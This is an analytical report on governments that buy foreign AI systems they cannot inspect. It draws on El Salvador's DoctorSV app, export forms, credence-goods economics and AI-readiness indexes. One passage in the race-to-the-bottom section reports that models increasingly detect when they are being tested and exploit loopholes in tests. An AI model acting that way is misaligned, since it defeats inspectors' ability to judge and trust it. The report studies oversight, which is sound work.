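# Exporting AI systems to states that cannot inspect them

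## What is exported, who buys it and what inspection takes

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems from foreign firms because few countries make their own. Ministries use them to answer citizens' questions, triage patients, monitor streets, assess taxes and aim weapons. The firms that build the most capable systems are in a handful of countries, whose governments increasingly promote and finance the sales. A buyer state (the government that acquires a system) may therefore depend on foreigners for the product, the knowledge of how it works and the credit to pay for it. Its inspection capacity is its ability to find out what an AI system does and to act on what it finds.

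In November 2025, for example, El Salvador's government launched DoctorSV, a public health service app through which patients consult a doctor assisted by AI. The government announced it with Google and the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean (CAF), according to CAF's *El Salvador launches DoctorSV, a pioneering digital health system in the world* (2025). BBC Mundo reported in Teletica's *Somos un experimento social* that the app runs on Google Cloud's AI and suggests diagnoses, treatments and laboratory tests. The government sought an 18-year, $75 million loan from CAF for a second phase, which extends the service to chronic illnesses such as diabetes. Amaya, in *GOES pide préstamo por $75 millones para Doctor SV*, found no breakdown of the spending in the draft decree and no explanation of how the money would improve the platform. The Legislative Assembly approved the loan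 with 57 votes, the Salvadoran outlet Dinero reported.

Before signing, the health ministry could have asked for test results on Salvadoran patients, had its own doctors try the system on old case files, and written inspection rights into the contract. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did. MercoPress (2026) reports a seven-year agreement with Google for at least $500 million, the details of which are still secret.

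The natural check at delivery is an acceptance test, in which the buyer runs the system on cases whose right answers it already knows. The only public figure comes from Guy Nae, a Google Cloud manager, who said in April 2026 that diagnosis had gone from almost a coin toss to 93% accuracy. Iván Solano Leiva, president of El Salvador's medical college, replied in El Diario Web's *Bukele aplicará IA al sistema de salud salvadoreño* (2026) that anyone who believes such a number does not know medicine, since a patient's history and a physical examination take a doctor to 85–90% of the diagnosis. Nobody can compare the two numbers without knowing which illnesses and patients they cover and what counted as a correct answer.

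Once the system is in use, the ministry would need its logs (records of questions and answers), the patients' later outcomes, and notice of every change to the model. Some checking may be under way. BBC Mundo mentions a clinical trial and a first short publication in *The Lancet*, though neither the government nor Google answered its questions. The programme has also paid for outside auditors. According to Infobae's *El gobierno de El Salvador solicita aprobación de préstamo por 75 millones* (2026), their task was to verify that the funds were used properly, which does not involve checking the diagnoses.

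### The forms of export

The parts of the system that a buyer holds determine what it could examine. The important parts are the code, the weights (the numbers a model learned in training), the data, the logs and the update channel, through which someone can change the software after delivery. The table shows the usual arrangement, but a contract can change any entry.

| Form | Code and weights | Data and logs | Update channel | What the buyer could examine |
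|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Supplier | Supplier, though the buyer can keep its own record of inputs and outputs | Supplier | Answers to test questions, on the version running that day |
| Open-weight model | Buyer has a copy | Buyer has the logs; the developer usually keeps the training data | Buyer | Behaviour, inner workings, the effect of changes |
| Safe city system | Supplier, in sealed form on the buyer's machines | Buyer has the video and most logs | Usually supplier, under a maintenance contract | Error rates on local footage |
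| Full-stack package | Differs by layer | Often on the buyer's soil | Whoever provides technical support | Whatever the contract allows, layer by layer |
| Weapon with AI functions | Manufacturer | Manufacturer has the training data; the buyer may get mission logs | Manufacturer | Performance in trials, plus any documents handed over |

A hosted model runs on the supplier's servers, and the buyer sees only inputs and outputs. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is one example. El Salvador's ambassador in Washington said in Infobae's *Milena Mayorga* (2026) that it would serve as a free tutor in 5,000 public schools. An education ministry can learn a good deal by putting thousands of test questions to such a tutor, but it cannot see why the tutor answers as it does. The supplier can also replace the model overnight, and the ministry's test results would not cover the new one.

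Putting test questions to a model is not especially expensive. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites a Stanford University evaluation that tested 30 models in 42 scenarios. Access to the closed models cost $38,001, and the open ones took about 19,500 hours of computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. A ministry testing one model for one task would need a small fraction of that money or computing time.

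The buyer of an open-weight model can download the weights, run them on its own machines, keep one version fixed and examine its internals. By late 2025 Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese firm Alibaba, had become the most downloaded on the main public repository, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Dias counts independent scrutiny among the advantages of such models, but warns that whoever modifies the weights can introduce new faults. If a contractor adapts an open-weight model and sells it to a ministry as an online service, the ministry has no more access to it than it would to any other hosted model.

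A safe city system, sold to police or city governments, combines cameras, face or number-plate recognition and a control centre. The buyer usually cannot inspect the recognition software, though having the equipment on its own premises can give an impression of control. A police force can still measure how often the software picks out the wrong person if someone assembles local test footage and counts the errors.

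A full-stack package combines five layers in one offer: chips and cloud, data tools, AI models, security measures and applications. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) asked American firms for such packages. American diplomats now offer 33 of them from what Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) describes as a "menu". One, led by the computer maker Dell, is for El Salvador. Infobae's *Estados Unidos impulsa un proyecto de inteligencia artificial* (2026) lists public security, hospital records and tax collection among its planned uses, and says that hardware, models and databases would stay in the state's direct custody.

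E&N's *El Salvador* is more careful about that custody. The business magazine points out that effective control would also depend on who operates the systems, who manages the permissions and what terms govern technical support. This seems right, because if a contractor abroad holds the administrator passwords and sends the updates, a server in San Salvador is not much different from a hosted model for an inspector. The terms may still be open, since E&N had found no public contract by 19 November 2026. Two US agencies are discussing credit for a related data centre that the Salvadoran state would own, but neither has committed funds, according to E&N's *EE.UU. considera financiar centros de datos en El Salvador*.

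Weapons with AI functions are probably the hardest AI exports to inspect. Manufacturers treat target-recognition software as a trade secret, and their governments may also treat it as a military secret. The buyer can test the weapon on a range against targets it chooses, but ranges seldom resemble the places where soldiers will use the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions still requires its parties to determine whether they may lawfully use a new weapon, including one acquired from abroad.

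### The four parts of inspection capacity

Inspection takes skilled staff, access to the system, legal powers and money. These multiply rather than add, so that a zero anywhere gives zero.

Access is useless without staff who know what to look for, and some of that knowledge is local. Dias describes evaluators in India who took up a standard test of bias in language models, which covers race, gender, religion and several other traits, but not caste. Before their first experiment, they had to go through the questions by hand, have annotators confirm that the questions made sense in India, translate them into seven languages, have people check the translations and devise new measures. An Indian ministry would have learned nothing about caste from a certificate based on the standard test. People who can do this work are scarce, and many leave for better pay in richer countries.

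Even an expert team can do little to inspect a system that it isn't allowed to query or whose logs it can't read. Inspectors also need continued access after delivery, because updates can make their initial findings out of date.

An inspector needs the legal power to demand documents and to suspend the system after a bad finding. Dias writes that most developing countries have no AI-specific law that requires testing or audits. Foreign law can also obstruct inspection. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act bars American companies from giving personal communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, unless a treaty or special agreement allows it. Occasionally a country's own law is an obstacle too. A Kenyan research centre had to use costly cryptographic methods to test AI safety without breaching data protection rules.

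Inspection takes money. Renting GPUs from Google Cloud costs between about $500 and $64,000 a month, by Dias's figures. The first public allocations for AI trust and safety were roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $65 million in 2025 for the United Kingdom's AI safety institute alone. Acting on a finding also costs money. A ministry that switches off a faulty system has to pay for its replacement, and if it bought the system on an 18-year loan, it still has to repay the loan.

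### Unable, not allowed, unwilling

Governments fail to inspect AI systems for different reasons, which outsiders easily confuse. Some lack the people, equipment or funds. Others are prevented by the contract, the supplier or a foreign law, and some do not want to inspect. Training courses help in the first case, but a contract that forbids testing requires better terms or rules in the supplier state (the country whose firms sell the system). These measures do little when a government is unwilling to inspect, so pressure has to come from courts, journalists, lenders or voters.

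El Salvador shows some signs of being unwilling to inspect what it buys. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) quotes an official of the National Bitcoin Office who called the country "the World's AI Sandbox" and contrasted it with states that build "regulatory walls". Alvarado and Reyes (2026), in *Bukele’s Close Friend Wins Contract in A.I. Health Experiment*, report that in May the government gave a contract for services in the AI health programme to a pharmacy chain whose chief executive is close to the president's family. Such ties give officials a reason not to inspect the software closely, though they prove nothing about the software itself. But the ministry may have full audit rights under the Google contract, which the public cannot read, and may use them quietly.

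The categories also overlap. Dias observes that political will may be weak where hunger or ethnic violence is more pressing. Dias also suggests a less visible cause, fear of the supplier state, which will make a government look unwilling to inspect when it is actually afraid to. The European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation from foreign developers, drew threats of tariffs, and a country that depends on aid could hardly withstand similar pressure.

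A state's capacity to inspect AI systems does not depend simply on its wealth or on whether it is a democracy. Qatar can afford the tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips that the U.S. Department of Commerce cleared for export (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026), but wealth directly supplies only one of the four parts of that capacity. China, an autocracy, has about 15% of the world's GPU clusters and a body dedicated to AI safety. South Africa is a democracy with one of the most advanced economies in Africa. It had the legal strength to keep the satellite internet service Starlink out for years over its ownership rules, the Atlantic Council notes, but in April 2026 it withdrew its own draft AI policy after readers found invented citations in it. Kenya, which is poorer, balked at the guarantees that Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 needed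 for a billion-dollar data centre, and it belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. The same government can be strong in one part and weak in another, which a single national score can hide.

### The suppliers and the two questions

The United States and China sell nearly the whole range. The US government, which has officially called AI "super intelligence" (SI) since September 2026, supports its exporters with diplomacy and with credit from its export bank, EXIM, for everything from chips to applications. China began earlier, combining state finance with technology exports under its Digital Silk Road, and the cloud arm of the Chinese firm Huawei markets joint cloud and AI packages in the Gulf and North Africa. Israeli firms are strong in surveillance software and in munitions that circle until they find a target, and Turkish firms are strong in armed drones. European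 companies sell biometric identification, defence electronics and some AI models. South Korea is among the newcomers and is lending Tanzania $170 million for an AI training institute. A director of the lending bank said in The Korea Times' *Korea Eximbank backs Tanzania's AI ambitions with $170 mil. development loan* (2026) that the project would help Korean companies looking for business abroad.

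The Korean loan shows why the effect of rivalry is hard to predict. A seller that fears losing an order may drop a demanding clause, and if its rivals do the same, the result is a race to the bottom. A seller that wants to stand out may instead offer training, documentation or a right to audit. To find out whether competition for customer countries lowers or raises safety standards, researchers would have to follow a particular standard, such as audit rights or a refusal to sell to abusive police forces, through comparable deals with and without a rival bidder, or before and after a rival entered the market. Export totals cannot answer the question, and neither can a supplier's published principles unless someone compares them with the signed contracts.

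The other question is what goes wrong when the buyer cannot inspect, control or audit the system. A convincing case has to identify the fault, the inspection that would have caught it, and what prevented the buyer from carrying it out. A list of harms is not enough, because AI also fails in countries with excellent inspectors and some governments intend the harm. Comparing the same product in two countries, only one of which could inspect it, would provide stronger evidence. DoctorSV is not a convincing case so far. IPS Noticias' *Bukele impulsa la telemedicina con la IA en El Salvador* (2026) found satisfied users, but the doctors' representatives doubt the official figures, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without the test data.

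## Theory: how competition among sellers affects safety that buyers cannot see

The officials and doctors who disagree about DoctorSV face a problem that economists have studied since 1970: the seller knows how good a product is and the buyer does not. Economists' models show how poor products can take over such a market even though buyers would pay for better ones. They also show when additional sellers help. The models deal with used cars, repairs and medical treatment, so whether they apply to governments that buy AI is open to argument.

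### Hidden quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars as the example. Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. At a lower price, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them and buyers face the same problem, until the market disappears. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade that never takes place as well as the losses of those who are cheated. Similarly, a ministry that cannot tell a sound diagnostic system from a poor one may buy neither.

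Credence goods are products and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Darby and Karni (1973) named them in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that economists now use the term in two senses. In the first, buyers do not know what they need. A car owner, for example, can see that a repaired car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as when someone buys organic food and cannot taste whether it is organic. A diagnostic app has both features. A health ministry that buys one may not know how much accuracy its patients need, and ordinary use will not show how many illnesses the app missed, because the patients it wrongly reassured may go elsewhere or die of something that looks unrelated.

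In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) worked out what keeps sellers of such goods honest. In their model, the buyer has either a minor or a major problem, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, and an expensive one fixes both. The seller can cheat by supplying the cheap treatment when the buyer needs the expensive one (undertreatment), by doing unnecessary work (overtreatment), or by charging for work it did not do (overcharging).

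Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that the market works without fraud if it has either of two safeguards, provided that buyers are alike and stay with the seller who diagnosed them. Under liability, a seller cannot leave the buyer's problem unsolved. Under verifiability, the buyer can prove which treatment it received. Verifiability works through prices, because a seller who earns the same margin on the cheap and expensive treatments has no reason to recommend the wrong one, and buyers can read the price list and avoid sellers whose margins differ. With neither safeguard, every seller supplies the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Buyers expect this and pay only what the cheap treatment is worth to them on average. If that does not cover the cost of diagnosis and treatment, trade stops. Competition from more sellers would lower the price, but buyers would still get the cheap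 treatment.

Liability is difficult to enforce. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out, a badly repaired machine may run for a while, and when it stops, the cause may be something else. A long guarantee also gives the customer less reason to be careful. AI suppliers can likewise blame a failure on something other than their product. If a police force loosens the matching threshold of its face recognition software and then arrests the wrong man, the supplier will blame the setting.

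Sellers can also exploit buyers' ignorance by selling them more than they need. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modelled two competing repairers whose customers can tell whether the problem is fixed but not whether all the work was necessary. They proved that this market has no equilibrium without fraud. A government might buy a full-stack package with layers it does not need, which would waste money and leave it with more to inspect.

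### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a supplier can offer a basic system or a safe one, and the buyer state loses 40 if the system fails.

| System | Cost to supply | Chance of failure | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 20% | 8 | 18 |
| Safe | 13 | 5% | 2 | 15 |

The safe system costs 3 more and reduces expected harm by 6. A buyer who could see the difference would pay up to 16 for it rather than take the basic one at 10.

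A seller of the safe system must charge at least 13, so if buyers cannot tell the systems apart, it loses to anyone who offers the basic one at 10 under the same description. A higher price does not prove that a system is safe, because a dishonest seller can also charge 13 for the basic one and keep the extra 3. Price competition leaves only the basic system on the market, and each sale leaves the buyer 3 worse off than the safe one would. If the service is worth 16 to the ministry, it would gain 1 from the safe system and lose 2 from the basic one. A ministry that realizes it would get the basic one therefore buys nothing, as in Akerlof's car market.

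A buyer that can inspect catches a cheating seller with probability q, and the seller then loses F. Cheating saves the seller 3, so it is not worthwhile if qF is at least 3. If the contract sets a penalty of 13, q must be at least about 0.23. If the seller would also lose 17 in profits on later orders, F is 30 and a q of 0.10 is enough. Fairly weak inspection can therefore keep a seller honest when the seller has a lot to lose, but no penalty deters cheating if the buyer has no chance of catching it.

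The buyer could instead make the supplier pay for every failure, without finding out which version it has. The basic system fails 15 percentage points more often, so a payment of 20 per failure cancels the 3 that the supplier saves by cheating. The buyer must still notice each failure and prove that the software caused it. If it can do this for only half of the failures, the payment has to be 40.

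One failure proves little, because the safe system also fails occasionally. If twenty buyers pooled their records and became suspicious at three or more failures among their twenty systems, they would detect the basic version 79% of the time and wrongly accuse the safe one about 8% of the time. These figures assume that the failures are independent, which is doubtful for copies of the same software.

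Inspection also costs money, and much of that cost is the same however many systems are inspected. An inspection office that costs 60 a year and saves 3 on each system breaks even at 20 systems a year, so small states have good reason to share an office or rely on another country's, as many do for medicines.

### What rivals change

If a ministry catches its only available supplier cheating, it can collect the penalty but may have to place its next order with the same firm, so F stays at 13. A rival supplier lets the ministry also move its later orders elsewhere, which raises F to 30.

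This threat works only if the later orders are profitable. The 17 in profit might come from ten orders at a price of 14.7, with a margin of 1.7 each. If rivals bid the price down to 13, the seller can lose only the penalty, and q has to be 0.23 again. A buyer who can inspect a little should therefore want rivals, but should not award the contract on price alone and should be suspicious of a very low bid. At a price of 14.7, the safe system still costs the buyer 16.7 in total, compared with 18 for the basic system at a price of 10.

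Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, studied markets in which the price cannot fall, such as procurement with a fixed budget. Sellers choose their quality, and the buyer sees only a noisy signal of it, such as a test score. A buyer facing a single seller has to reject products with low scores, or the seller would cut quality. With more sellers, cutting quality becomes riskier, because a poor product is less likely to get the top score. The buyer can then accept lower scores without encouraging sellers to cut quality, so trade fails less often, and once enough sellers compete, quality rises too. But if the signals are too noisy, no trade happens however many sellers there are.

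Wolitzky's result strongly supports the idea that competition and inspection work together, but it depends on a buyer who is willing to refuse the deal. A minister who has already announced the launch date may not be willing to do so.

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory of credence goods in a laboratory with 936 undergraduates. The students traded for 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. Each buyer had an even chance of needing high quality, which cost the seller 6, or low quality, which cost 2. Sufficient quality was worth 10 to the buyer, and insufficient quality was worth nothing. The experimenters switched liability, verifiability, competition and reputation on and off. The table gives the results without reputation. Undertreatment is the share of buyers who needed high quality but got low quality, and the last column is the share of the possible gain from trade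 that the players achieved.

| Safeguard | Sellers to choose from | Average price paid | Undertreatment | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One | 7.08 | 53% | 18% |
| None | Four | 5.35 | 73% | 13% |
| Verifiability | One | 6.44 | 60% | 16% |
| Verifiability | Four | 5.19 | 53% | 34% |
| Liability | One | 7.77 | Impossible | 84% |
| Liability | Four | 5.42 | Impossible | 92% |

Without safeguards, competition cut prices by about a quarter but did not make sellers more honest. Undertreatment rose, but not by a statistically significant amount, so the experiment is better evidence that competition fails to help buyers who cannot inspect than that it harms them. Even with four sellers to choose from, these buyers earned less than they would have by refusing to trade.

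Competition can harm such buyers if it drives out sellers who would have been honest anyway. In the experiment, 27% of the sellers who faced no safeguards and no rivals supplied the right quality in every round. An honest firm with a comfortable margin can afford to do this, but it may not survive if rivals force prices down.

Verifiability helped much less than the theory predicts. About 95% of the price lists made low quality more profitable for the seller, and many buyers traded anyway. This is discouraging for buyers who rely on paperwork. A certificate that names a model's version makes the delivery verifiable, but it is of little use to a ministry that doesn't know which version it needs. Competition does seem to help when buyers can observe quality after purchase. Dulleck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of that kind by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which the market worked better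 when buyers could choose among sellers. The participants were students playing for about €14 each, and a finance ministry with lawyers may behave differently.

Outside the laboratory, sellers seem to notice which buyers can check their work. Chiu and Karni cite a field experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the best route. They also cite a study of Ticino, Switzerland, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. An AI company always knows which government it is selling to, and can easily find out whether that government employs anyone who could test the product.

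### Governments that discount the harm

The calculation so far treats all the harm as the government's own loss, but a patient given the wrong diagnosis or a man arrested by mistake has no part in the negotiations. Let w be the share of the harm to its people that the government takes into account. It will pay the additional 3 only if 6w is at least 3, so w must be at least 0.5. A government with a w of 0.3 values the safe system's advantage at 1.8, and would buy the basic system even if it could inspect both perfectly. In surveillance, w may even be negative, if the government wants its opponents to fear the cameras.

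Courts that make the state compensate victims raise w. So do elections and newspapers, if people can find out what went wrong. A government with a low w has little reason to pay for inspectors, so a lack of inspectors may result from indifference.

### Race to the bottom or to the top

The race-to-the-bottom argument also applies to the governments behind firms. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a widespread belief that states must give up safety oversight to stay ahead in AI, and argues that doing so makes all of them less secure. Abiri mainly discusses rules for domestic developers, but the same logic can apply to exports.

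Suppose two supplier states are competing for an order worth 5 to the winner, and the buyer will take the cheaper system. If both states require their firms to sell the safe version, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 2.5. If only one state drops the requirement, its firm can sell a cheaper, basic system and is sure to win. But suppose also that selling a basic system later harms the supplier state by an amount h, through scandals or damaged relations.

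- If h is below 2.5, each state drops the requirement whatever the other does. They share the orders as before, and the buyer gets a worse product.
- If h is between 2.5 and 5, each state keeps the requirement as long as it expects the other to do so. An agreement could hold without enforcement, but suspicion could also destroy it.
- If h is above 5, neither state allows the basic system.

Only evidence can show whether real cases resemble the first of these. Abiri cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which concluded that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. If AI rules are similar, a state would lose few orders by keeping them. But governments act on the losses they fear, and JD Vance, the US vice president, warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

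The evidence on AI firms is mixed. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that races create pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing, but they do not measure this effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. Firms in a simple race to the bottom would not have published such frameworks. But most such measures are voluntary, and firms can do less than their frameworks promise. Bengio and colleagues also report that testing before release has become harder, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. This lowers q even for expert inspectors, so F has to be higher to keep sellers honest.

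The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite movement, which he called the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and manufacturers met them to sell in its large market. Other states later adopted similar limits, and manufacturers that already complied had less reason to resist. A large, strict market such as the European Union could do the same for AI, and patients in El Salvador would then benefit from European inspections.

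The California effect depends on suppliers selling the same product to everyone. In the worked example, a supplier saves 3 on each basic system it sells to a customer who cannot tell the difference. If a separate basic version costs 300 a year to maintain, it is profitable only if the supplier sells more than 100 a year. For AI, the cost of a separate version depends on the safeguard. A hosted model that refuses to help with a crime will usually refuse in every country, and the developer would have to do extra work to change that. But customers get audit rights, access to logs, tests on local data and training for operators only if someone writes them into the contract, and leaving them out saves the supplier money. The California effect is therefore likely to be strong for the model itself and weak for the safeguards that depend on the contract. Even the model may suit the strict market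 better than the buyer's. For example, the standard bias test that Dias describes leaves out caste.

Reputation might protect buyers even without a regulator. Akerlof lists brand names among the remedies for hidden quality, because a disappointed customer can stop buying anything that carries the name. He observed that American chain restaurants are mostly on highways between cities, where customers are strangers who cannot judge the local alternatives. A ministry that prefers Google or Huawei to an unknown contractor is probably relying on brand names in the same way.

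But reputation depends on buyers hearing about failures, and a confidentiality clause can prevent that. In the experiment, buyers knew only their own history with each seller, and reputation barely changed the rate of undertreatment, which was 56% with reputation and 53% without it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also mention models in which reputation does harm. For instance, an honest mechanic may avoid recommending an expensive repair that the car needs, for fear of looking like a cheat.

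Firms from the same country also share a reputation. If ministries judge "American AI" or "Chinese AI" as a class, a firm gets only a small part of the benefit of being careful and only part of the blame for being careless. This gives the supplier state a reason to inspect its exporters. India did this for ordinary goods in the 1960s, when some form of quality control covered about 85% of its exports, according to a newspaper report that Akerlof quotes.

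### Whether exports spread good standards

Some hope that a careful supplier will improve standards in the countries it sells to. Muğurtay (2024), in *The Janus-Face of Innovation*, sees developing countries as having to choose between affordable AI and governing it well, but suggests that assistance programmes, technology transfer and regional AI hubs could give them both.

The worked example shows how this might happen. If the careful supplier stays away, a ministry that cannot inspect buys the basic system from someone else. If it instead sells to the ministry and trains its staff, q might rise from almost nothing to 0.23. Every supplier that faces a penalty of 13, including the careful supplier's rivals, would then have to be honest.

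There are several reasons to doubt that a careful supplier's standard will spread. A firm may be careful at home because regulators and courts are watching, but abroad it can save the same 3 by cheating as any other firm. Its training may cover only its own product. Staff who know one company's tools cannot easily test another's, and the ministry then finds it harder to switch, which lowers F. Training does not improve w either. Muğurtay also argues, without counting contracts, that AI exports come with few conditions, in which case there may not be much of a standard to spread. A ministry's later purchases would provide better evidence. If a careful supplier's audit clauses appeared in the ministry's contracts with rival suppliers, the standard would have spread.

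### Sales that governments subsidise

Supplier states sometimes sell below cost or lend at low rates to gain influence or to win customers for their firms. Muğurtay notes that donors often give aid for their own political and economic reasons. If a supplier state pays 4 of the cost of the basic system, the price falls to 6 and the total cost, including expected harm, falls to 14, compared with 15 for the safe system. A government that inspects perfectly and counts all the harm to its people will then choose the basic system. Any subsidy above 3 has this effect. The choice is reasonable for the country as a whole, but the people harmed by the failures may see none of the savings.

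A subsidy for the safe system has the opposite effect. If the subsidy is more than 3, the price falls below 10, so even a government that cannot inspect the system and does not care about the harm will take the offer. The supplier state then has to check what its own firm delivers, because the firm could collect the subsidy and ship the basic version.

When most of the money comes from the seller's own government, a cheating seller has less reason to fear angering the customer and more reason to fear angering that government. The customer may also hesitate to switch suppliers if that would endanger a loan, a supply of weapons or diplomatic support. On the other hand, a government that two powers are courting can ask both of them for more. It might ask for audit rights and training if its w is high, but if its w is low it will probably ask for a lower price or a loan without the usual conditions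 on aid.

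## Surveys and indexes: how much inspection capacity buyer governments have

The worked example depended on q, the chance that a buyer catches a cheating supplier, and on w, the share of the harm to its people that a government takes into account. Nobody seems to have measured either for governments that buy AI. Researchers have scored countries on their readiness to use AI and on their commitments to use it responsibly, and national audit offices have surveyed one another about their skills.

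### What the indexes count

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks 195 governments in its Government AI Readiness Index, most recently in December 2025. The index combines 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. According to the definitions Credit Libanais reproduces, policy capacity means designing and carrying out AI policies that follow a national vision, and governance means having clear principles for developing and adopting AI. A government could score well on both without employing anyone who has tested a model. Resilience, which covers preparedness for AI-related risks, probably comes closest to measuring inspection capacity.

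A country's scores on different parts of Oxford Insights' government AI readiness index can differ widely. Egypt scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity but 62.81 for resilience and 57.5 overall, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. The Philippines scored 57.76 overall, according to Cruz (2025), *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*. Its highest score was also for policy capacity, at 84.5, compared with 56.62 for resilience and 48.11 for infrastructure (Context.ph, 2026). Changes in rank are even less informative than overall scores. Egypt rose 14 places in a year by gaining 1.9 points, and Oxford Insights changed its method between the two rankings.

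The Global Index on Responsible AI covers more of what matters to an inspector. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, released the second edition in July 2026. It hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, and they gathered more than 68,000 data points. The researchers recorded whether each country had a law or policy on each topic and, separately, whether anyone was carrying it out.

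The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a framework existed, and in 45% in the Global South. In the Global South, 78% of the frameworks were not binding. The weakest result concerned governments' own systems, with only 18% of countries, or about 24, requiring public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. An audit office in one of the other countries may not have a list of systems to choose from. IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results* reports that the first edition of the index, in 2024, counted 43 countries with some form of AI impact assessment and 35 with ways to obtain redress.

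Even the implementation figures overstate inspection capacity, because budgets, programmes and consultations counted as evidence along with monitoring systems and oversight bodies. In Africa, governments had implemented 66% of their frameworks on labour and skills but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability, so they seem to find it easier to set up training than to restrict what ministries do.

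The two indexes disagree about which countries are doing well.

| Country | Oxford Insights rank (of 195) | Responsible AI score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 43.58 |
| Singapore | 7 | 45.21 |
| South Korea | 8 | 47.69 |
| Japan | 14 | 55.66 |
| Egypt | 51 | 41.26 |

The four Asian countries rank in exactly the opposite order. Nigeria scores 45.93 on responsible AI, slightly ahead of Singapore, although Singapore's government runs some of the most active AI testing programmes in the world. The index measures commitments to human rights, which helps explain this result. It is a rough guide to w, and Oxford Insights' index is a rough guide to how well a government can use AI, but neither is a good guide to q.

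UNESCO's readiness assessments are country reports written with the cooperation of the government concerned, and they do not rank countries. They cover procurement rules as well as strategies, which helps a ministry find its own gaps. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* describes the method as a way to turn principles into national policy. However, a government that cooperates in its own assessment has some influence over how frank it is, and outsiders cannot easily compare the results. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, scores central governments on oversight bodies and on transparency about algorithms, according to its *Adopting and governing AI in government*. These items are closer to inspection, but few of the governments relevant here are members, and Germany and the United States did not take part in the 2025 round.

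### Scores, budgets and staff in three countries

Brazil scores 63.3 on responsible AI, ten points more than the United States. But according to Dias's figures, its first allocation for AI trust and safety was less than a tenth of the $82 million that the American AI safety institute received in 2025. Brazil also has a strong audit court, which has used software to search public tenders for irregularities since 2017 and helped write an international guide to auditing machine learning. If any large buyer state outside the rich world can inspect what it buys, Brazil is a good candidate because of the court's experience rather than the country's score.

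Kenya scores only 39.53, yet it joined other governments in testing models in 2025. Its audit office has a unit for system assurance and data analysis, and is piloting AI to review the financial statements of more than 9,000 public entities. These skills are useful, but using AI to review accounts is different from inspecting an AI system. Dias does not report a budget for Kenya's AI safety work.

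Egypt has a perfect score for policy, and its audit office currently chairs the world association of such offices. The technology audit it contributed to an international training programme covered the information systems of a state-owned oil company. That audit shows little about whether Egypt could test an imported diagnostic model.

India's $2 million budget comes to about a seventh of a cent per person, Brazil's $7 million to about 3 cents, and the British institute's budget to roughly 94 cents. These figures exaggerate India's shortfall because much of the cost of inspection is fixed, but a country of its size will use far more systems than its budget could cover. Staff figures are harder to find, and a country's score on either index doesn't show how many people in its government could test an AI system.

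### What audit offices can do

National audit offices are well suited to inspect AI systems because they exist in nearly every country, can already legally demand documents, and report to parliaments. At their 2025 world congress, they adopted a declaration that included auditing the state's use of AI, according to the State Audit Office of Latvia's *The experience and ideas of SAI Latvia inspire colleagues*.

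There seems to be no published count of how many audit offices have audited an AI system. The largest recent survey, which the Egyptian office ran for the congress, had replies from more than 60 offices. Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* reports that 92% believed AI could improve audit results and 90% planned to use it. Those questions were about using AI to carry out audits. The OECD's *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* reports on a consultation with 15 audit institutions on the same subject, which found that limited technical expertise was holding them back.

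The best-known audits come from rich countries. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) reviews them. The British audit office and the European Court of Auditors examined strategies and coordination, while the American office looked at, among other things, how federal agencies report their AI and how the defence department buys it. The Dutch office went further in 2021 and examined algorithms in use, which were relatively simple and did not use machine learning. It still warned that the government could become dependent on outside suppliers, who hold proprietary rights and process personal data.

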